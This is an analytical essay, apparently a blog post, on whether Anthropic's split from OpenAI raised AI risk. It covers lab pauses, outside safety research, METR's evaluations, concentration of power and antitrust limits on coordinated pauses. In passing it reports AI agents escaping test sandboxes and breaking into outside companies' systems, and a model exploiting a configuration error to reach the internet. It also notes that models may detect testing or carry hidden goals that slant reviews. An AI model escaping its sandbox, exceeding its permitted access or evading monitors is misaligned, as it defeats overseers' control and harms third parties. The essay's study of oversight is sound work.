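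In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. Its framework had committed it to pause once a model reached the Critical level, so it kept its written promise, at least for a while, despite competition from other labs. OpenAI said the tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

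Anthropic did not join in, arguing that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A lab would say this if it really was safer, but also if it saw a chance to pull ahead.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a monitoring system caught one of them exploiting a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The company acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow its releases.

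Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause had been a real competitive disadvantage. They complained that they didn't know what standards their rivals were applying, and called for shared ones. Altman had already told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, though agreement could be hard to reach.

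The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also held back some launches until it had better safeguards against misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Earlier in the year, it had withheld Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from February to June. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

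The blog Tech Trenches gives little weight to the November announcement, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed in its October share prospectus a delay of more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger still believes that something in the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

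Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. The rise is weak evidence that shareholders will tolerate a short delay, and it doesn't show how they would react to a long one.

Each lab slowed down while its rivals carried on, which the simplest race models do not predict. OpenAI paused first and Anthropic delayed later, which also looks a little like the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems, and its rivals could not tell how much it had really slowed. A lab that holds back a release can also keep using the model for capabilities research, which Anthropic's 14-day rule prevents only briefly.

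The two labs acted together on a narrower problem in December. Their research had uncovered weaknesses in cryptography, which they reported to the US government and said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this line of work. The labs did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

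Rivals who had refused to hold hands in February could therefore agree on how to handle a dangerous discovery. Agreement was fairly easy because the danger was specific, a government agency was involved, and neither company earns much by publishing ways to break encryption. Agreeing to train weaker models would cost them far more.

### Would a lone lab feel the same pressure?

A lab without rivals would still have investors and customers to satisfy and large chip bills to pay. Leike complained that OpenAI put products before safety, and he did not blame a competitor. An undivided OpenAI that needed revenue might also have given his team too little compute.

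Suppose a new model would bring a lab an extra $200 million a week. A six-week delay for safety testing would then cost $1.2 billion, whether or not the lab has a rival. If a rival uses those six weeks to win away customers worth $50 million a week for the following year, the delay costs another $2.6 billion. Rivalry causes only the second cost, and any one split causes only part of that. Labs don't publish either figure, so outsiders can't tell which cost a hurrying lab is trying to avoid.

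The companies' explanations don't settle whether competition caused these retreats. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited both "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation when it dropped its promise to pause. A company also has a reason to emphasise its rivals, because fear of being overtaken sounds better than a desire for revenue. Google DeepMind's retreat is harder to attribute to a need for money, since its parent company has other large sources of income. But Google also answers to shareholders and has an older business to protect from AI.

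There is also little record from before the split to compare with. The labs wrote their first detailed safety frameworks in 2023, more than two years after Anthropic's founders left. The closest thing to an earlier promise is OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the lab committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. That clause was far more generous to rivals than any either lab has now, but OpenAI wrote it when it had little revenue to lose and AGI seemed far off.

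Anthropic's current policy may eventually provide a better test. The company has promised to pause if it gains a clear lead with a highly capable model. Pausing would suggest that rivalry had made it less cautious, but if it carried on, commercial pressure would be the more likely reason.

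## Can outside safety research keep up?

Even if both labs maintained their own safety work, a split could do harm by leaving people outside the labs too little time for theirs. tchauvin assumes that progress in outside safety research depends on how much time passes, because institutions can recruit, train and publish only so fast.

### What ten lost months would cost

Gan's model of the takeoff period contains a version of this assumption. Its stock of safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows by 0.086 a month. At every level of capability, the hazard is e^(−S) times what it would be without that knowledge. A year of research adds 1.03 to S and so cuts the hazard by 64%.

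Two racing labs finish the takeoff period in 27.7 months in this model, and three finish in 18, because each added rival raises the reward for hurrying. The third lab's cost in lost knowledge is as follows:

1. After 27.7 months, S is 0.086 × 27.7, or about 2.39.
2. After 18 months it is only 1.55, which is lower by 0.84.
3. Since e^0.84 is about 2.3, the hazard on arrival is 2.3 times higher at the same capability and pace.
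4. To make up the loss, researchers would have to do 27.7 months' work in 18, which means working 54% faster.

Cumulative hazard over the whole takeoff period rises by less than this, from 0.76 to 1.39 (about 1.8 times). The increase is smaller partly because faster labs spend fewer months at each dangerous level.

These figures are illustrative. Gan chose 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a target based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. S covers everything anyone learns about safety, including what the labs' own staff learn. If outsiders produced half of that knowledge and the labs' researchers did not speed up, outsiders would have to more than double their pace.

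A bigger weakness is that Gan assumes what tchauvin needs to show. In Gan's model, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast for the same compute by the end of takeoff, but it doesn't speed up safety research. Safety research also doesn't benefit from the growth in total compute, a limitation Gan lists.

This assumption matters a lot. If safety knowledge never grew, going slower would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer. In that case, even a coordinated industry would not slow down in Gan's calibration. So on this argument, someone who thinks safety research achieves very little has no reason to regret losing ten months of it.

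### How many people do this work?

According to a count published online in September 2025, about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, a growth rate of about 26% a year. Another 500 did non-technical work such as policy, up from 100. The 600 include the labs' own safety teams, so the number of outside researchers was smaller, although one reader thought the count had missed dozens of organisations that do some safety work.

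OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. The number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, and compute has grown even faster. If recent rates continued for three years, the technical safety field would double while Anthropic's compute budget grew 64-fold.

Steady growth in outside safety research makes an earlier arrival more damaging, because the lost months are the ones when the field would have had the most people. To fit 27.7 months of research into 18, a field growing by 26% a year would have to work 70% faster, compared with 54% for a field of constant size. Growth would help offset the loss only if the split itself caused some of that growth.

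Budgets are also small. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in little more than a day. In late 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman systems. A British-led fund for alignment research started in 2025 with £15 million, and its backers included Anthropic.

Much outside safety research depends more on people than on chips, so comparing compute budgets understates its strength. The British institute, for example, reported that an AI agent had acted without permission while the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5. That case was separate from the four break-ins that Anthropic itself found and discussed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

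### Could AI do the research?

If AI models can do safety research, outsiders might speed up along with the labs. Anthropic's investigation of those four break-ins shows how much checking a model can already do. Claude models had entered real companies' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be offline. To look for other cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. One person spending a minute on each of those transcripts would have needed more than 80 years of full-time work.

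An outsider could not have run that search without Anthropic's transcripts. The reviewer was also from the same model family as the models under investigation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise includes Claude's review of part of the company's risk assessment. A model with hidden goals could slant such reviews, so people still need an independent way to check them.

Even reliable automation might not make up for an earlier arrival. Suppose that models able to double the pace of safety research are available for the last third of the takeoff period. In an 18-month takeoff, outsiders would then do as much work as they would have done in 24 months at the old pace. In a 27.7-month takeoff, they would do 37 months' worth. To match that in the shorter takeoff, they would still have to work 54% faster, because the longer takeoff also gives them more time with the models.

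Late access makes the shortfall larger, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a short takeoff than of a long one. If outsiders in the example got their research models four months after the labs did, roughly as long as Anthropic withheld Mythos, they would do 20 months' worth of work in the faster world and 33 in the slower one. They would now have to work 65% faster in the faster world to get as much done as in the slower one. Anthropic held Mythos back to protect computer systems from attack, so caution about releasing a model can slow outside research.

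Automation would close the gap only if it helped outside researchers more in the faster world than in the slower one. An extra lab might do this by lowering the price of strong models or giving researchers earlier access to them.

Better safety research would probably lead the labs to go faster, because the danger would be lower. When Gan models safety research as 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 63% if the labs keep to their old pace, but only to 66% if they speed up. In the cases with more productive safety research, the faster pace cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

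### What rivals let outsiders see

More labs could give outside safety researchers more chances of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents that companies use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic went further in October and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. By mid-November OpenAI also had new evaluators, whom Zvi's *AI #195* calls "somewhat embedded".

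OpenAI may have been following its rival, or it may have been acting on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies had signed in September. According to Gan, the accord asks each signatory to use an independent external auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary and does not require companies to publish the results. The government could have asked an undivided OpenAI for the same commitment.

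Rivalry also limits what evaluators can see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture from METR's team because evaluators can also work for other companies and might leak it. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

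Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's findings. It can still demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

This kind of access helps oversight more than it helps research. Six people who can read almost everything may notice that a lab is taking too much risk, but a university researcher learns only what those six can publish. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report made the work harder for others to check.

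Sharing material with outsiders can also help a lab find its own mistakes. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Anthropic discovered only while assembling material for METR that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in.

### Money and people

Labs and their staff can also pay for outside research. The split created a company worth $1.8 trillion, and some of that wealth may reach outside researchers. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in protest at the race, has pledged to donate his equity. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $90 billion in November. A thousandth of that would be several times what the British-led alignment fund started with, though a public benefit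 fund may well have other priorities.

Researchers who depend on a lab's money may hesitate to criticise it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, donations fund METR and it takes no payment for its evaluations, but the labs give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also uses the models for its own research and engineering, so losing a lab's goodwill could slow that work.

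Public alarm might bring more people into outside safety research. Zvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that a growing number of lab employees resigned in protest in autumn 2026. One was David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches. People like Robinson know how a lab makes decisions, which is hard to learn from outside. Some former lab employees have moved into outside safety research, including Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR.

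But this wave of resignations came when the labs were already moving very fast. Someone inspired by it to start a doctorate might not finish before transformative AI arrives. Experienced people who change jobs can help sooner, but there are few of them.

Labs also hire outside safety researchers. Evan Hubinger, for instance, worked at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute before joining Anthropic. In late 2026, the number of engineers Anthropic was moving into safety and related work was roughly the number of people the whole technical safety field gains in a year. If Anthropic recruits experienced outsiders to guide these engineers, total safety work may rise while outside research shrinks. A split makes this more likely because it gives outside researchers two rich employers to choose from instead of one.

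### What METR could and could not check

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much outsiders depend on what a lab gives them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July, including one it had not released. In the report, Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals or behaviour at odds with what people intend) that it had failed to detect.

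In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

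The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions and read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. But a reviewer who sees only a report cannot find an incident that the company has missed or left out. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also used other internal materials, written answers and staff interviews.

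Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

With deeper access, METR could test another part of the August report more thoroughly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

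Outside review had also exposed weak evidence in Anthropic's previous report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. The model did so well on most tests of autonomy that those tests could no longer measure its limits. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and points out that it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the report did not justify its conclusion that the risk was very low, but accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

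More access doesn't solve every problem. METR (2026) warned in March that alignment tests may be less informative if the model detects that it is being tested. In June METR tried but failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself.

Without internal data, outsiders can also misjudge how fast AI is advancing. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate apart from one jump with Mythos, but the unreleased models rule that out. METR reached its estimate of roughly double the earlier pace only after studying about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Outsiders who believed the lower figures would have planned for more time than they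 had.

Findings about a model also go out of date as labs replace it. METR's October review came fourteen weeks after the date the August report covered. At the doubled pace, fourteen weeks brought about as much progress as six months had before. By early November Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. METR's May verdict covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic had had Mythos-class models since February.

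### Which research has to wait for the labs?

Some safety research can't begin until a lab has built the model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or checking how well the lab monitors it. Other research doesn't require a frontier model. Outsiders can work on the theory of why AI systems develop unintended goals, write better tests, or design rules for audits. They can also use small models to develop ways of reading a model's internal workings, although these methods may fail on larger models.

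In Gan's model, when a third lab joins a two-lab race, safety research that needs a model from the second half of the capability scale loses about three weeks, while research that could have started at the beginning loses nearly ten months. Two labs reach the halfway point after 24 months and cover the second half in 3.7 months. Three labs reach it after about 15 months and cover the second half in about three.

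The calendar-time claim therefore fits research that doesn't need the labs' newest models better than research that does. For work on the most advanced models, early access could matter more than the date of arrival. Even with two labs, researchers would have less than four months for this work, and three weeks would be a fifth of that time.

Models that anyone can download, such as those from Alibaba and DeepSeek, let outsiders do some of this work without a lab's permission. But if Chinese labs stayed six to seven months behind American ones through a takeoff like Gan's, researchers who had only these models would not have access to a model from the second half of the scale until the takeoff was over.

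## Would one undivided lab have stayed alone, and been safer?

The effect of a split is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second, so people who disagree about Anthropic are often imagining different histories in which its founders stayed at OpenAI. Suppose, with invented figures, that existential risk is 20% with the split:

| What happens without the split | Risk | Effect of the split |
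|---|---|---|
| A less careful rival takes the break-off lab's place | 22% | 2 points lower |
| A similar rival appears two years later | 19% | 1 point higher |
| The lab has no close rival | 12% | 8 points higher |

If these histories have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, the split adds 0.8 percentage points of risk on average. The effects of the first two on that average cancel out, so the whole increase comes from the third. If the first and third swap probabilities, the split adds 2.8 points.

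### Rivals that were coming anyway

OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's later restructuring, reproduces the email. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December and recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google, so OpenAI was itself in small part a break-off from Google.

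Anthropic's founders could later make the same argument about OpenAI, and Musk could make it about both when he started xAI in 2023. Each may have been right that the existing labs would carry on regardless. But every new lab gave the next founder another rival to worry about. If one lab's entry provokes another's, the second lab is one of the first's effects, and the first lab's founders cannot excuse themselves by saying that the second would have appeared anyway.

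OpenAI's critics have argued in online discussions that its founding meant there were two leading labs instead of one, and that two are harder to coordinate. One critic accepted that more labs would probably have appeared before AI became truly dangerous. A former OpenAI researcher recalled that many people there thought timelines depended mostly on better hardware and on research elsewhere. The researcher considered the acceleration OpenAI caused a significant downside, but thought critics greatly overestimated it.

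The same researcher described an argument, common in OpenAI's early days, that going slowly could be dangerous. If chips keep getting cheaper while AI research lags, whoever works out how to use them can scale up very suddenly. Early progress uses up some of this "hardware overhang", so AI improves more gradually later. The researcher thought the effect was real, and probably did more good than the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed at the time. But acceleration did more harm in other ways, such as leaving the safety community less time to grow. If the argument is right, a month of acceleration in 2021 brings transformative AI less than a month closer.

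OpenAI would not have been alone in 2021 even if Anthropic's founders had stayed, because Google Brain, DeepMind and Meta's AI lab were already large. Anthropic was therefore not OpenAI's first rival, and in Gan's model a first rival does far more harm than a fourth.

Counting labs can mislead, though, because a distant rival puts little pressure on the leader. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the frontier and others will struggle to catch up. On that view, Anthropic is the second lab after all. But Google is a serious candidate to replace it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an independent index of coding agents.

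The same article reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models seldom trail American ones by more than six to 12 months. The leading American labs are even closer to each other, so without Anthropic, OpenAI might have led Google by only a few months. Even with no other American labs, OpenAI would probably have led Chinese labs by about a year at most, unless they had fallen further behind because they had fewer American models to copy.

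A split also does less harm if it only brings forward a rival that would have appeared anyway. Suppose someone would have founded a similar lab in 2023 if Anthropic had never existed. The split then added a rival for two years, when no lab could build anything that threatened humanity. The number of labs after 2023 would have been the same either way, so the lasting harm would be any speedup from the early rivalry, such as the few weeks that ChatGPT's early release may have gained. If nobody would have founded such a lab, the split added a rival for the dangerous years too.

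xAI is the obvious evidence that another rival was coming. It had the money, having raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But xAI didn't need Anthropic to be absent in order to appear. Musk founded it two years after Anthropic, and both companies kept growing. To show that Anthropic took the place of a worse lab, its defenders would need an example of a lab that failed to start, or failed to grow, because Anthropic had already taken the investors or staff it needed.

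### Which later break-offs joined the race?

Later departures offer a rough test of how easily a new lab can take a missing lab's place. The main ones have had very different aims:

| Break-off lab | Where its founders came from | Did it join the frontier race? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (2023) | Google DeepMind and Meta | Yes, but it has trailed the leaders |
| xAI (2023) | Musk had co-founded OpenAI; others came from several labs | Yes |
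| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Mainly OpenAI | In its aim, but it planned no product before superintelligence |
| Reflection AI (2024) | Google DeepMind | It set out to, with models anyone can download |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Mainly OpenAI | Only partly; its first product helped customers adapt other developers' models |
| Periodic Labs (2025) | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No, it works on materials science |
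| AMI Labs (2025) | Meta | No, it is pursuing an alternative to language models |
| Ineffable Intelligence (2026) | Google DeepMind | In its aim, through systems that learn from their own experience |
| Discovery Loop (2026) | Google | No, it works on tools for scientific research |

Unlike Anthropic, none of these labs has overtaken its parent. Anthropic's founders feared that the rising cost of training would soon shut newcomers out, and the record since fits that fear. Musk could finance xAI through his fortune and connections, which few founders can match.

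This weakens the claim that a rival as strong as Anthropic was bound to appear. Many talented people left the labs and raised billions, but most chose a narrower goal or stayed well behind. They may have done so partly because Anthropic already existed. Without it, a team that now builds tools for chemists might have tried to build a general chatbot to compete with the leading lab's.

Labs trying new methods might affect timelines even if they aren't at the frontier. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs will hardly change the date if scaling is enough, but if transformative AI needs a new idea, one of them might find it before the largest labs do. The departure that created that lab would then have mattered more than any other, even though it had looked harmless.

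### If Anthropic's founders had stayed

If OpenAI had never split, Altman would probably still have been chief executive and Brockman president, with Amodei leading a powerful group beneath them. That group had pushed to train GPT-3 as fast as possible. In 2020, then, Anthropic's future founders were helping to speed OpenAI up, though they might also have slowed it down had they stayed.

OpenAI's non-profit board had the formal power to restrain the lab's leaders by dismissing the chief executive. Because of the split, the board lost one member who worried about AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stepped down in 2021. But his successor, Helen Toner, shared that worry and voted to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023.

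The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023 failed because nearly all the staff threatened to leave, not because the board lacked caution. If Anthropic's founders and the people they would have recruited had still been at OpenAI, fewer employees might have sided with Altman. But Microsoft would still have offered jobs to anyone who followed him, and employees would still have wanted to protect the value of their shares. Even if a compromise had kept the lab together in 2020, a larger split might have followed three years later, when the technology was more valuable and the dispute more public.

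Anthropic is a test of whether cautious people can restrain a lab they lead. Some of its staff think they can't. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Joe Benton left its safety team shortly before Jacob Coxon resigned, and that Benton said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Benton planned to work on independent evaluations instead. If people like him could not slow Anthropic enough, they would probably have had even less success at OpenAI.

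Worried employees can also act together without sharing an employer. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An undivided lab might have had a larger cautious faction, but its managers could have dealt with it privately. A statement from one company's staff is also easier to dismiss as an internal dispute than one signed by employees of four rival companies.

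### What a second lab is for

Defenders of the split can reply that one lab gives the world only one attempt at making advanced AI safe. A writer on an online forum preferred having several projects, two of which had solved safety, to having one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The writer also argued that once one lab had shown that a safe approach was commercially viable, its competitors would have no excuse for doing worse.

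Whether this is right depends on what the other labs can do after one succeeds. Suppose five labs each have an independent 40% chance of learning to control a superintelligence:

- If one success protects everybody, for example because the first safe system helps to contain the rest, the chance of a good outcome is 92%. With one lab it would be 40%.
- If one failure destroys everybody, all five have to succeed, which happens only 1% of the time.

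Real labs lie somewhere in between, and their chances of failure are not independent. A break-off lab starts with its parent's methods, so it's more likely than an unrelated lab to share its parent's mistakes. That makes it less useful as a second attempt, but if any one failure is fatal, sharing methods adds less risk than using independent ones.

A second lab also gives outsiders something to compare the first with. If only one company had ever trained a frontier model, it could call any practice impossible or too expensive, and few people would know enough to disagree. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that with fewer projects, fewer people have both the expertise and a reason to expose a competitor's fraud or abuse.

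### One organisation with too much power

The most serious objection to an undivided lab is that it might control a technology nobody else could match. A small group that used advanced AI to seize permanent control could destroy most of humanity's prospects without killing anyone, so people who fear this count concentration of power as an existential risk in itself.

Concentration of power was one of OpenAI's original concerns. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a mistake to set up the company in a way that would let him become a dictator. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still begins his discussion of what could go wrong with the question of who will hold power.

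Forethought's unfinished note *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. This could happen if AI improved itself so quickly that no competitor caught up. The project would not need to plan a coup, since everyone else would gradually come to depend on it.

Competitors can limit this power in several ways, according to Forethought's longer analysis. A company with a rival has to sell its best systems to keep up, so other people get to use them, whereas a lone project could keep them for itself. A lone project could also more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, because fewer outsiders would be able to detect it. And a government would probably work more closely with one project than with five, which would weaken another check on both.

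But a rival only limits the leader's power if it's close behind. In Gan's three-lab race, the second half of the capability scale takes only about three months, so a lab three months behind would be halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top. To limit the leader's power, a rival would have to be within weeks of it, and in the basic race model being that close makes both labs cut corners on safety. People who favour a second lab as a safeguard against tyranny may therefore have to accept a higher risk of an accident.

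### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a rival that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead, but only if the rival is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the passage as evidence that OpenAI recognised the danger of a late race. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that the pledge might typically apply when the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

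If OpenAI kept this promise and the other project was Anthropic, it would in effect reverse the split just when rivalry was most dangerous. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, the promise and the rest of the charter survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

The condition no longer looks remote, since Altman has said AGI will probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. But OpenAI itself would have to decide that another lab was safety-conscious, shared its values and was closer to AGI. Given how Altman and Amodei regard each other, it's hard to imagine OpenAI readily deciding all three in Anthropic's favour. With the labs only months apart, OpenAI could also honestly believe it was about to retake the lead.

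Keeping the promise would also be expensive. OpenAI had no shareholders in 2018, but it now has investors who funded it to compete. If it handed its staff and chips to Anthropic, those investors would probably sue.

### Should there be just one Western project?

Some people would go further than keeping OpenAI whole and merge every Western frontier lab into one project. Only this extreme version of an undivided lab would leave no domestic competitor. In an analysis first published in December 2024, Forethought weighs how such a merger would affect racing, power and security.

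A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, although teams inside it might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining the labs' chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution at the most dangerous stage. But a larger project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and a government that had created the project to beat China might be politically unable to pause it. China might merge its own labs in response, or try harder to obstruct American development.

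Gan's arrival-time formula gives a rough estimate of how much mergers would change the race. Suppose an American lab would finish the takeoff period in 18 months and a Chinese lab, with about a third of the compute, in 24.5. If the American lab doubles its compute by merging with an equal, it finishes in 14.4 months and its lead grows from 6.5 months to about ten. If the Chinese lab then does the same, it finishes in about 20 months. The American lead shrinks to less than six months, slightly shorter than before either merger, and both labs finish earlier than they would have without merging.

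The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, so its models would be harder to steal. But they would also be more valuable targets, and attackers might start sooner. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more to protect models from less capable thieves than from China.

Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that a single project would do more harm than good because of the danger of concentrated power. It also thinks anyone very sure of the opposite is mistaken. Supporters of a merger can fault Forethought for expecting government regulation to be able to control the worst effects of racing between several Western labs. Since Forethought first published the analysis, several of those labs have weakened their promises to pause, and the United States still has no law that limits the speed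 of development. If competing labs remain unregulated, keeping them separate is more dangerous than Forethought assumed.

People who favour having several labs can answer that a government unable to regulate five companies could hardly control one that had all their chips. A single project could also easily later abandon the rules meant to restrain it, since no competitors would be ready to take its customers.

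### What competition law allows

Managers of one company can slow or stop a project whenever they like. If the company splits in two, a joint decision to do so becomes an agreement between competitors, which could be challenged under American antitrust law.

The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a coordinated pause could fall into this second category. The legal danger depends on its design:

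1. If each lab decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
2. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work.
3. If the labs sign a formal pausing agreement with each other, a court might condemn it without considering its purpose.

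The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an agreement in an antitrust case. A court may not accept safety as a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead thinks that a court might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but that a lab's lawyers would still fear years of litigation and triple damages.

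In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development, which they said could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on the companies' own public statements, as Stan explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

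Officials have been less worried about ordinary cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes several current and former antitrust enforcers who doubt that the labs need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". OpenAI also sees no need for a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

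Those statements mostly concern sharing tests and warnings, though, rather than slowing down. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect labs that share information about threats such as loss of control or cyberattacks, but it would not obviously protect an agreement to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing protections for joint research are also only partial.

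The simplest solution is a law that requires every lab to stop or slow down at a given point, because labs that obey a law are not conspiring. The law would also remove much of the legal advantage that an undivided lab has over two separate ones. In June, Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon.

### An accord without a speed limit

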